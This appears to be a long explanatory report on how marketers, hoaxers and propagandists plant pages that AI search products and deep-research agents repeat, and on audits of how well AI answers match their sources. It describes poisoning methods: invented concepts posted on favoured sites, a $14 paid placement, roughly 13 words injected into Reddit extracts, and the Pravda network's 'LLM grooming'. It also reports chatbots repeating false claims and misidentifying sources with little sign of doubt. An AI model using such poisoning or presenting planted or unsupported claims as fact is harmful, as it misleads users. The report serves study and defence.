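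The category leaders can't replace that missing comparison because they were already better known. A more useful test would compare each client with a similar brand that bought no articles, or the same brand before and after a campaign. Buying articles for an invented brand would also help, since it has no earlier reputation. Even the gap between clients and leaders is uncertain, because with only 14 questions, the data are compatible with clients trailing by 37 percentage points or leading by seven.

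The number of articles placed for a client in the previous year had no clear relationship with how often the client appeared in answers, and a separate test of 40 clients gave the same result. The client's category mattered much more. Clients appeared in at least 79% of answers in five categories, including exam preparation, but in no more than 17% in four others, including cat food. The researchers couldn't explain the difference.

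In the earlier set of answers, a client appeared 59% of the time when at least one cited page named it, and 15% of the time otherwise. This fits the idea that the articles influenced the answers, but a popular brand would tend to appear in both anyway.

The case of a bicycle brand is more direct evidence that a planted claim can end up in an answer. The network had published 1,185 articles naming the brand, many of which described road-bike makers as "one king and four queens" and named the client as king. Wenxin repeated this hierarchy in two of its three answers, and Gemini repeated it while citing one of the network's articles. AI Overviews did better, naming an established rival as king and attributing the client's title to commercial promotion.

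An official record can limit what such articles achieve. When Tang and colleagues asked whether a stock-advice company in the network was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned its regulatory penalty. GEO vendors, which also advertise through the network, fared better. When asked which vendors were good, the AI products named at least one of those advertisers in 21 of 25 answers.

### Where accurate product information ends

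Marketers argue that much of GEO is just clear communication. Eller College of Management's *How AI Search Is Reshaping Retail* (2026) presents it to shops as a way to stay visible when customers ask AI tools what to buy. Digiday reports that the vitamin company Olly rewrote parts of its product pages to explain its subscription discount, which had confused new customers, and that the changes to those pages raised website revenue. Figma made a similar case to The Atlantic, calling its lists "one way we help people understand what Figma does".

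The argument works well for facts that the seller knows best, such as an air purifier's price, size and filter model. An AI answer is more likely to get these right if the manufacturer's page states them clearly.

Wen and colleagues distinguish harmless from malicious GEO by whether the content is truthful and verifiable. That test catches invented statistics and fake endorsements, but it can miss a company that ranks itself first without making a false statement, or a paid Reddit post that accurately describes a real purifier. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that commercial content is often accurate and within the rules.

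A useful test of a claim from a marketing page is to name its source and see whether the claim is still as informative. "According to the manufacturer, a replacement filter costs $40" is just as useful as the price alone. "Shopify ranks Shopify first" gives a shop owner almost no reason to choose Shopify. "Owners find the BreezeOne quiet" is much less useful if it becomes "people paid by the manufacturer say the BreezeOne is quiet".

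Olly's subscription terms pass this test, because a shopper loses nothing by learning that they came from Olly. The company's library of blog posts may not, since The Atlantic lists it as a variation on the self-promotional listicle.

Software could restore some of the missing attribution. Wen and colleagues propose labelling an answer when it cites a page that contains affiliate links or code marking the page as sponsored. This would identify many commission-based rankings, including HouseFresh's honest ones, but not a Reddit post whose author did not disclose being paid.

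## What happens when false pages are planted

It is hard to prove that a marketing article changed an AI answer, because the brand might have appeared anyway. Reporters and researchers have avoided this problem by publishing claims they invented. If an AI search product repeats one of these claims, the claim almost certainly came from the planted page or a copy of it.

### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". He ranked himself first, ahead of real reporters who had given permission and others who did not exist. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, he claimed to have eaten 7.5 hot dogs at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, which has never taken place. Within 24 hours, the Gemini app, AI Overviews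 and ChatGPT were repeating his claims. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat them, though Gizmodo notes that it may just have been slower to pick up the page.

The subject was almost a perfect data void, since hardly anyone had searched for it and no other page covered it. That changed once the BBC reported the hoax. When Gizmodo tried the question later, AI Overviews answered that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating, and ChatGPT, when pressed, dismissed Germain's title as fake. It isn't clear whether the companies had intervened or the products had found the new articles.

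Another of Germain's hoaxes was still working in March, when the interviewer in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* searched for "best traffic cops at Hula-Hooping". The overview described a Miami officer who manages traffic while keeping three hoops spinning.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried and failed to take the hot-dog title with an article about a later contest. Germain thinks his claim had more support by then because the BBC and several blogs had repeated it, even though the BBC had called it false.

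Germain's test covered only a few products and had no control, but he also found commercial examples. AI answers described a brand of cannabis gummies as "free from side effects", which is untrue, and used companies' press releases to recommend hair-transplant clinics in Turkey.

### Where ten products get their citations

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, planted articles on a larger scale and measured the results. To find out which sources AI search products cite, they first put 120 questions, roughly half in Chinese and half in English, to ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Perplexity, Grok and six Chinese products in March 2026. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains.

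Some products relied heavily on a few sites. Wenxin took 70.8% of its citations from its 20 most-cited domains, while DeepSeek took only 20.5% from its top 20. Google and Grok cited Reddit most, Perplexity cited YouTube most, and ChatGPT cited Wikipedia most. Several Chinese products favoured their owners' sites. Doubao, which belongs to TikTok's parent company ByteDance, took 25.9% of its citations from ByteDance sites, 13.5 times the share those sites received from the other products.

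Ordinary account holders could publish on about eight of a typical product's ten most-cited domains. A frequently cited domain may therefore have no editor checking what appears there, although the cited pages weren't necessarily amateur work, since broadcasters also post on YouTube. The researchers tried to register and post harmless test messages on 22 of these sites. Fifteen had low or medium barriers to both steps, and 18 either reviewed posts within minutes or showed no sign of reviewing them. Reddit was one of the harder sites to post on because its communities often require a record of well-received posts and delete newcomers' contributions.

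### Eight of ten products cite an invented concept

In April 2026, the researchers published 27 articles, one on each of three subjects on each of nine publishing sites that the AI products favoured. The first subject was the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented method for improving spacecraft fuel tanks. The second was the real debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, to which they added a made-up statistic from a made-up firm. The third was an invented keyboard that supposedly reduced wrist pressure by 62.3%.

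Each article contained "markers", distinctive names and figures that the researchers could recognise in an answer. Before publishing the articles, the researchers checked that the ten products' answers did not already contain these markers.

Within seven days, eight of the ten products had cited an article about the invented concept. For each of the other two subjects, only three products cited an article. The table counts answers from the day a product first cited an article on the subject.

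| Subject | Products that cited an article | Answers counted | Answers citing an article | Answers containing a marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 | 205 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Debate about programmers | 3 | 85 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 | 85 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

These percentages leave out the days before the first citation and the products that never cited an article. Over the whole week, 17.5% of the 1,004 answers cited a planted article and 7.5% contained a marker. If about a third of the 1,004 answers concerned the invented concept, its markers appeared in roughly 20% of that third.

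The products also differed widely. Doubao, Grok, Wenxin and Kimi produced 62 of the 66 answers behind the 32.2% figure, while ChatGPT and Google produced two each. Perplexity cited the articles in 37% of its answers but never used a marker. A marker shows only that the claim appeared in the answer, possibly with a warning.

The researchers then repeated the test with ten more invented subjects, including a late-night soy-milk stall and a theme park, and posted one article about each on three sites that had worked well. Of all 2,100 answers, including those from before the first citation, 28.8% contained a marker. This was higher than the earlier 7.5%, probably because every subject was invented and the researchers used only their most effective sites. The only subject that failed completely was a scented storage box, whose name the AI products seem to have misinterpreted as something else.

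Deleting an article did not immediately remove it from the answers. The researchers deleted all 27 original articles after day 11, but Doubao was still citing the ones about the invented concept on day 15.

### Why existing pages dilute a planted one

When someone asks about the Cactus Gravity Protocol, no other pages compete with the planted articles. But a question about junior programmers brings up years of surveys, news stories and opinion pieces. To change the answer, a planted article has to rank above most of them to reach the model, and the model then has to use the article's invented statistic instead of the real figures in the other pages.

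Liu and colleagues' results suggest that existing pages on a subject reduce both citation and repetition of the planted articles. Once a product had started citing the articles, it cited them more than three times as often for the invented concept as for the debate. Citations also led to more repetition for the concept, with about one answer containing a marker for every two that cited an article, compared with one for every five for the debate and one for every eight for the keyboard. The keyboard was also invented, but a question about which keyboard to buy brings up reviews of real ones.

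The subjects also differed in other ways, including the kinds of question the researchers asked, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of competition.

Publishing more articles about an invented device on one site increased its citations, but with diminishing returns. A device with one article received 24 citations across the ten products, while another with 20 articles received 128, about five times as many. Each number of articles was tested with a different device, so some of the difference could come from the devices themselves.

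### Forty posts that no product cited

The choice of publishing site could matter more than the number of articles. For five little-visited travel destinations, Liu and colleagues published one article on a site that the AI products often cited and a conflicting article on one they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site appeared first in all five cases. The most successful of the less-cited sites needed 20 articles before any product used them. Forty articles on a WordPress site that the researchers hosted themselves produced no citations within a week.

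Germain had also used his own website, and a single article was enough, most likely because nobody else had written about hot-dog-eating journalists and a search had nothing better to return. The travel destinations were real places with little coverage, but any existing travel page could compete with the WordPress articles, as could the researchers' own conflicting article on the favoured site.

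Other differences may have contributed. A working journalist's website may be easier for search engines to find than one set up for an experiment, and the two tests used different questions. Publishing the same invented story on both kinds of site would help separate these explanations.

### A $14 purchase

Liu and colleagues also paid a GEO vendor to promote an invented microscopy technique, posing as scientists who wanted more attention for a recent publication. The vendor charged $14 and published 13 posts on five Chinese sites within 28 minutes of confirming the payment. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its invented terms, which had not appeared in any answer before the purchase.

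The posts came from older accounts that had published material for unrelated businesses, which fits the paid network that Tang and colleagues traced on Bilibili and Baijiahao. But this was one purchase from one vendor, on a subject with no competing pages, so it shows that such a service can work but not how often. A vendor promoting a real purifier would have to contend with competing pages, as the invented keyboard did.

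### Thirteen words on a page that agents keep finding

A deep-research agent is an AI system that runs many searches over several rounds and writes a long report with citations. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that agents often arrive at the same few pages even when people word their questions differently. One bad page could therefore affect the result, even though the agent reads many pages.

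They ran 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling a Comcast subscription or finding brunch in Detroit, through three openly available agents called STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved were user-generated, most of them from Reddit. For each page, the researchers calculated its recurrence:

recurrence = questions on a topic for which the agent retrieved the page ÷ all questions on that topic

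OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing two vacuum cleaners. For almost every topic, each agent retrieved the same user-generated page for at least two questions. Someone who comments on such a page could therefore influence answers without knowing how the questions are worded.

The researchers tested this without posting anything online, by placing software between each agent and the search engine. For each topic, they chose the user-generated page that the agent retrieved most often. Whenever that page came up, the software added about 13 words promoting an invented business or product to the short extract the agent received. If the agent's searches didn't find the page, the agent didn't see the promotion.

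| Agent | Retrieved the altered page | Named the invention, if it retrieved the page | Named the invention, all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The last column is the product of the other two. For Co-STORM, 60.6% × 50.6% = 30.7%. The researchers state in their abstract that 38–51% of generated reports were affected, but those figures match the middle column, which covers only reports whose agent retrieved the altered page. Across all reports, the range is 22–37%.

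One of the affected reports described Sol Azteca, a Mexican restaurant near Austin that doesn't exist, as "highly recommended". When STORM retrieved an altered page, it always named the invented roadside-assistance company but never the invented cryptocurrency. For weight-loss supplements, the agents never retrieved the altered page, probably because few user-generated pages recurred on that topic.

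Thirteen words are a large part of an extract that is normally about 25 words long. In a second test, the agents received whole Reddit threads, and the researchers added about 130 words to the end of the three pages that recurred most often. The addition made up less than 4% of the text the agents retrieved, but 18–31% of all reports named the invention.

Reddit moderators had already complained to 404 Media about companies promoting peptides in this way, so the researchers also tried 460 questions about supplements, adapted from Reddit posts. Co-STORM retrieved altered text for 21.5% of them. It named a nonexistent compound in 10% of all its reports, or 46.5% of those where it had retrieved the text.

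The simulation made attacks easier in some ways than they would be in practice. No moderator could delete the added words, and in the short-extract tests they always appeared in the part of the page that the agent received. The researchers also chose topics on which people tend to consult forums, and the agents wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model.

Commercial agents may be less exposed, but the researchers couldn't attack them without publishing false material on the live web. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and only 0.4% of those from OpenAI's Deep Research. Either product could have retrieved more such pages without citing them. Blocking user-generated sites altogether stops this attack but also excludes honest advice from the same forums.

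### The Pravda network

Propagandists also publish false pages that end up in AI answers. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual language model whose developers excluded the network's sites from its training data. The network had more than 190 sites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024.

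Few people seem to read these sites. The Decoder reported that one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The articles are mostly copied from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, concluded that the network appeared to be aimed at chatbots instead of human readers. This tactic became known as "LLM grooming", which means filling the web with false claims so that language models pick them up in training or through search.

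In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to questions about 15 such stories.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed both the figure and the explanation. They objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of questions, had used obscure ones, and had counted answers that mentioned a claim only to identify it as disinformation. In their own test, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, four times each from both Manchester and Bern, and found that only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim.

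Links to the Pravda network appeared in 34 answers (8%), nearly all of them from Copilot. Four of these answers used the links to support a false claim. Most of the others warned readers about the claims, but about a third of them treated the Pravda sites as one side of "conflicting reports".

All 34 answers came from narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered, such as specific claims about biological laboratories in Armenia, rather than from questions about broader claims that reputable outlets had already debunked. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that data voids were responsible and that there was little evidence of successful grooming.

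### Deliberate targeting or a data void?

These explanations are compatible, because one concerns why someone published a page and the other why an AI product used it. Germain planted a false article, and it worked because of a data void. A propagandist who invents a scandal about an obscure official also creates a void, since no reporter has had a chance to investigate it. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create voids artificially. Riddle argues that their findings don't contradict NewsGuard's, and Lawfare describes some false stories as seeping into AI answers and others as direct attempts to corrupt the systems.

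The evidence is stronger for an effect through search than through training. A link to a Pravda page shows that the product retrieved it. If the network's 3.6 million articles had changed what the models learned, the false claims should turn up in answers to broad questions and persist when the model can't search the web. Alyukov and colleagues found no sign of the false claims in answers to broad questions, though 13 questions are too few to rule this out, and they did not test the models without search.

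Even if data voids are the explanation, the network can still do harm. Its operators can publish on thousands of obscure subjects at little cost, and only a few need to match a question someone eventually asks.

### Audits in 2026

More recent audits have found higher rates than Alyukov and colleagues did. In July 2026, the British think tank Demos reported on 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda organisation under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026), about one in six answers supported or strengthened the claims, 31% used them without mentioning where they came from, and 52% rebutted them. In one case, a model from the French company Mistral confirmed a false story that senior Ukrainian officials were mining cryptocurrency at state power stations, and cited the foundation.

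The highest rates come from the Global Disinformation Index, which chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. In its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%. Claude did not repeat the hot-dog story, but it evidently does not resist all planted claims.

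| Audit | What the questions covered | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | 33% of answers repeated the claims |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions, some broad and some narrow | 5% supported the claims |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned organisation | About 17% supported the claims |
| GDI, October 2026 | Subjects chosen as data voids | 70–71% repeated the claims |

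The increase from 5% to 70% in 18 months can't show how much worse chatbots became, because the audits tested different models and "repeated" is a looser standard than "supported". The most important difference is that GDI looked for subjects where only the propagandists had written much, while Alyukov and colleagues included some that reputable outlets had covered thoroughly. None of the audits estimates how often people ask such questions, so none of the percentages applies to AI answers in general.

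Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom group, investigated a different problem and found that most chatbots give people access to material from Russian state outlets under EU sanctions, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). The EU blocked two of those outlets, RT and Sputnik, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. An answer could summarise an RT article accurately, attribute it to RT, and still give someone in the EU access to material the sanctions were meant to block.

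## Whether answers match their sources and the facts

An answer can summarise its sources accurately and still be wrong, so a full check means comparing the answer with the pages it cites and then finding out whether those pages are right. The largest audits do only the comparison, because software can do it in seconds, while checking the facts can take a reporter days.

*How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (Elliott, 2026) describes how confusing the second step can be. Elliott was finishing a story for ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, when a Google search suggested that the reporting had missed something major. The search led to a fictional website for a real company, a multinational oil-storage business. The phone numbers listed online for the company were the same as those of a Houston baklava caterer and a Dallas-area taxi service. An answer that copied the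 website faithfully would have matched its source, even though the website was fictional.

### Checking one claim at a time

In their audit of trending Google searches, Xu and colleagues compared 7,491 AI overviews with their cited pages. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, first split each overview into single factual claims that made sense on their own. An overview about the 2026 NFL draft became 13 claims, with separate claims for each session's start time and for each of three television channels showing the event. The model then used the text of the cited pages to give each claim one of five labels.

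| Label | What the cited pages contain | Example of a claim | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | The claim itself | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| Vague | Broader or less exact support | The 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m. | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | Statements that conflict with each other | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A contradiction | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (a cited page describes a flyby) | 2.7% |
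| Omitted | Nothing about it | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS | 7.0% |

Xu and colleagues counted the first two labels as support, and by that count 89.0% of 98,020 claims were supported. The remaining 11.0% are not necessarily false. For example, AXS may well sell Coachella tickets, but none of the cited pages mentions it.

Two people checked samples of the model's work by hand. In 100 overviews, they judged only 24 of the 1,379 extracted claims faulty, but they found 273 facts that the model had missed, about one in six. They then relabelled 100 claims, 20 from each category, and agreed with the model on 98. In both disagreements, the model's label was too generous. One of the checkers was an author of the paper, so the validation wasn't fully independent.

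The method also leaves out some of the sentences that matter most to readers. Xu and colleagues told the model to skip advice, opinions and praise, because nobody can verify them the way they can verify a date. The count would have excluded both the suggestion to put glue in pizza sauce and a claim that one air purifier is the best choice for a bedroom.

### Failures that the method created

The researchers didn't collect text from Facebook, Reddit, YouTube and six other social platforms, which are hard for software to read. If an overview took a fact from a YouTube video, the model had nothing to compare it with and could mark the claim as omitted. Of the claims labelled incorrect or omitted, 5,658 (59.9%) came from overviews that cited at least one user-generated page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the overall failure rate would still be about 5.3%, down from 11.0%. The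 actual rate is probably between the two, since one video is unlikely to support every doubtful claim in an overview.

Weather caused a different problem, because Google takes temperatures and forecasts from live data and the researchers often collected the cited pages hours or days later. An overview that correctly gave the temperature at noon could disagree with the page that evening. In the Climate category, which consisted largely of weather searches, only 48.2% of claims had support. School closures had a similar effect in Jobs & Education, where support rose from 76.9% to 87.7% once the researchers excluded live questions. But Climate supplied only 128 of the overviews, so weather probably explains only a small part of the 11%.

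Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of an overview's sources was largely independent of how well those sources supported its claims. On average, the sites cited for sports were much more credible than those cited for technology (0.748 against 0.629), but the cited pages supported close to 89% of claims on each subject when live questions were excluded. Replacing weak sources with strong ones would therefore not by itself remove the unsupported claims.

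### From single claims to whole answers

Readers usually see a whole answer, and an answer with many claims has many chances to go wrong. The median overview made 12 claims. If each had an 89% chance of support, regardless of the others, the chance that all 12 had support would be:

0.89¹² ≈ 0.25, or 25%

In 41.9% of the overviews, every claim had support. One reason the share is this high is that the unsupported claims were concentrated in some overviews, which left more of the others with none. Overviews with any unsupported claims had an average of 2.5 each, compared with about 1.8 if the same errors had been distributed at random. In 64 overviews, no claim had support.

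Overviews also vary in length. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of them make 4 claims and half make 20. The average is still 12 claims, but 63% of the short overviews and 10% of the long ones would be fully supported, or 36% overall.

The 41.9% may be too high, because the model never checked the facts it had failed to extract. The failure rate also depends on the unit counted: in the same overviews, 11% of claims fail, but 58% of answers contain at least one failure. Percentages from two audits can therefore look contradictory only because they count different things.

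### When the pages are wrong

To get from support to truth, one also needs to know how often the cited pages are right. Let S mean that a claim is supported. The probability that a claim is true is then:

P(true) = P(S) × P(true | S) + P(not S) × P(true | not S)

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(true | S) is the share of supported claims that are true. Xu and colleagues measured only P(S), at 89%. The other inputs here are invented. Suppose that half of the unsupported claims are true, and that the cited pages are good enough for 95% of the supported claims to be true:

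(0.89 × 0.95) + (0.11 × 0.50) ≈ 0.90, or 90%

Now suppose the system cites worse pages, and only 60% of the supported claims are true:

(0.89 × 0.60) + (0.11 × 0.50) ≈ 0.59, or 59%

The answer has lost more than a third of its true claims, but an audit of whether sources support the claims would give 89% both times. The formula can also be used to calculate what a company would gain by making its model copy pages perfectly.

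| Supported claims that are true (invented) | True claims, with 89% supported | True claims, with 100% supported |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 95% |
| 60% | 59% | 60% |
| 40% | 41% | 40% |

Copying sources perfectly raises accuracy by five percentage points when the pages are good and by about one point when they are mediocre. When the pages are bad, it makes the answer slightly less accurate, because the model's unsupported claims were more reliable than those pages.

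### More accurate, but harder to check

For *The New York Times*, the AI start-up Oumi tested whether Google's AI overviews were correct and whether their sources supported them. In October 2025 and again in February 2026, it ran 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a widely used test of factual accuracy, and checked the overviews against the known answers. According to Search Engine Land, accuracy rose from 85% with Google's Gemini 2 model to 91% after the upgrade to Gemini 3.

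Support got worse over the same period. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reported that in October, the linked pages did not fully back up 37% of the correct answers. In February, the figure was 56%. Combining the two measures gives the share of all answers that were both correct and fully backed by their links:

October: 0.85 × (1 − 0.37) ≈ 54%

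February: 0.91 × (1 − 0.56) ≈ 40%

A reader was therefore more likely to get the right answer in February but less likely to be able to confirm it from the links. This may be because a stronger model answers more from its training data or adds details its sources lack, but Oumi's figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

Google responded that the study had "serious holes". Still, the February result is close to that of Xu and colleagues, who used different searches and a different method a month or two later and found that 58% of overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. SimpleQA is also a limited guide to ordinary use. Its questions have known answers, which makes them easy to mark, but few shoppers ask such questions. The improvement from 85% to 91% is little evidence of how overviews handle a subject where sellers wrote most of the pages.

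### News

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on one of the largest audits of AI answers about the news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about current affairs in 14 languages. They found significant problems in 45% of the answers.

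That figure covers several kinds of fault, though it is often taken for the share of answers that were false. According to Library Learning Space, 31% of the answers had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attribution, and 20% had major accuracy problems, including made-up details and outdated information. An answer with correct facts could still fail if it credited them to the wrong broadcaster.

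In its press release, the EBU (2025) described the problem as systemic and not tied to any one assistant. All four assistants had it, but Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of the others, mainly because of poor sourcing.

This was the second round of the research, after a BBC study published in February 2025, and the results had improved somewhat between the two. It is harder to tell how they have changed since October 2025. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows the EBU still relying on the October 2025 figures in July 2026, although at least Google had upgraded its model by then.

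For CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight AI search products could identify the article an excerpt came from. In February 2025, its researchers gave each product an excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten per publisher, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The task was easy for a search engine because the researchers used only excerpts that brought up the original among Google's first three results. Together, the products answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

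The products rarely signalled uncertainty. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles but signalled doubt only 15 times. The paid services Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 gave more correct answers than their free counterparts, but also more wrong ones, because they declined fewer questions. Many links also could not be used to check an answer. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages.

The CJR test measures whether a product can identify where a text came from, which a reader needs to know before checking anything else. It doesn't measure how often AI answers about the news are true. People seldom paste in a paragraph and ask who published it, and the researchers ran each query only once. The results closely matched the Tow Center's earlier study of ChatGPT, published in November 2024, so there was no sign of progress over those few months. The CJR results predate the models now in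 use by more than a year and a half.

### Public rules that change

More recent tests found fewer invented facts and more outdated ones. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. The subjects included voter ID and support for asylum seekers. No chatbot repeated the main false claims about the sensitive subjects, and many answers were reliable. But some presented outdated information as current, or rules from one part of the United Kingdom as applying to all of it.

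These errors may occur even when the source page is good. An answer could repeat last year's benefit rates from a government page that was accurate when written, or apply official guidance on voting in England to another country. Either answer would be wrong even though an official source fully supported it. Full Fact plans further rounds over the next year, which should show whether the chatbots improve.

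AI tools make similar mistakes about consumer rights. The British consumer group Which? reported in *Can you trust AI?* that, on one question, some tools suggested dubious premium services when free ones existed. It also found that Copilot wrongly stated that any cancelled or delayed flight qualifies for a full refund, and that ChatGPT described travel insurance as mandatory for visits to Europe's Schengen area. British tourists don't legally need it. These examples don't show whether the chatbots misread good pages or repeated bad ones.

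### Health

Xu and colleagues found that health had the highest rate of support of any subject in their audit, at 94.8%. They suggest that Google may apply stricter standards to subjects where a mistake could harm someone's health or finances. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only 74 overviews of trending searches, which are unlikely to include many private questions about symptoms or medicines. The audit also excluded advice, so it would have checked a statement about what a drug treats but not a recommendation to take it.

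Other research is less favourable. Xu and colleagues cite work by Hu, Baumann and others on baby care and pregnancy, which found inconsistencies between AI overviews and the pages they cited. They also cite a 2025 evaluation of medical references by Kevin Wu and colleagues, in which 50–90% of responses from language models with web access were not fully supported by their sources. That range is far higher than the 5% failure rate for health overviews, but full support is a much stricter standard. By that standard, 58% of the overviews on all subjects also failed.

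None of these figures measures medical accuracy. Allaham and Diakopoulos found that about 12% of chatbot answers on health had no links, so there were no cited sources to compare those answers with.

### Propaganda and conspiracy theories

Chatbots now do fairly well at debunking well-known falsehoods. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, August 2026) reports on a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard that used questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, and did so more reliably than search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots.

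*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test that put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled in June. Every chatbot caught the false premise.

Two months later, the Global Disinformation Index found that two models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites about 70% of the time. The results seem to conflict, but the Index deliberately chose data voids, which are topics with few reliable pages. Reporters around the world covered the attack on the monastery, so a search could find plenty of accurate pages.

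An Australian study found the same pattern within a single product. In January 2026, Kateryna Kasianenko, Ashwin Nagappa and Caroline Gardam spent a week collecting AI overviews and ordinary Google results about two conspiracy theories. One is that aircraft trails are "chemtrails", part of a secret programme to modify the weather. The other is that "15-minute cities", a plan for putting shops and services within easy reach of people's homes, are a plot to monitor and control residents. The researchers searched for each subject using both neutral wording and wording a believer might use.

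*Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Ramsay, 2026) summarises the researchers' findings. Most overviews rejected the theories, even for the believers' searches, although many called them misinformation without explaining why. The overviews handled chemtrails better. That theory dates from the 1990s, and Google had already demoted pages promoting it after researchers criticised its search results in 2015. For 15-minute cities, 12.5% of the overviews presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate.

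In response to the query "15 minute cities versus smart cities control", one of these overviews said that critics focus on control, "blurring the lines between convenience and surveillance". Critics do make that argument, so the sentence would probably pass a check of whether its sources support it. But the overview gives the argument too much weight, because it doesn't indicate to readers that the alleged plot to control people doesn't exist.

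The believers' searches also brought up unreliable ordinary results, including YouTube videos and Facebook posts promoting the theories. In response to the study, a Google spokesperson said that the vast majority of overviews are accurate and that, like traditional search, they aim to match web content "to the words in your query". Matching the query's words may be part of the problem because, as with the query about whether the Holocaust occurred, a phrase such as "15 minute city segregation" may match believers' pages better than city planners' pages.

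## How a written answer spreads a weak page's claims

When a misleading page appears in a list of links, its reach depends on how many people click on it. If an AI search product repeats a claim from the page in a written answer, the claim can reach everyone who gets that answer, including people who would have scrolled past the link.

### Reach in a list and in an answer

For N searches on the same question, the comparison is roughly:

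People who open the page from a list = N × share of searchers who click on it

People who see its claim in an answer = N × share of answers that use the claim

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people ask which air purifier is quietest. If 5% click on a seller's page, 50 people open it. If 40% of the written answers repeat the seller's claim, 400 people see it, eight times as many.

The difference depends on where the page would have ranked. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recorded real Google searches and hid the AI Overviews from some participants. When an overview that would have appeared at the top was hidden, the first ordinary result got about 23 clicks per 100 searches, the second 9 and the third 5. The table combines these click rates with the invented 40%.

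| Position in the list | Clicks per 1,000 searches | People who see the claim in an answer | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 230 | 400 | 1.7 times |
| Second | 90 | 400 | 4.4 times |
| Third | 50 | 400 | 8 times |

Pages lower in the search results can gain the most exposure from an overview, because hardly anyone would have clicked on them. The same is true of sites that don't appear on the first page of results at all, and Xu and colleagues found that overviews often cite such sites.

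These figures overstate the gap in some ways. Seeing a sentence in an answer is weaker exposure than opening a page, and some of the 400 people won't read that far. An answer might also mention the claim only to reject it. People can also pick up a claim from a link's title or snippet without clicking, so the list reaches more than 50 people.

The effect reverses when the system leaves the page out. If a chatbot shows only its answer, the page's reach falls from 50 people to zero. AI Overviews keep the ordinary links, but fewer people click on them. In Agarwal and Sen's data, the third result got about 2 clicks per 100 searches when an overview appeared above it, compared with 5 when the overview was hidden. An overview that leaves out a weak page can therefore cut the page's audience by more than half.

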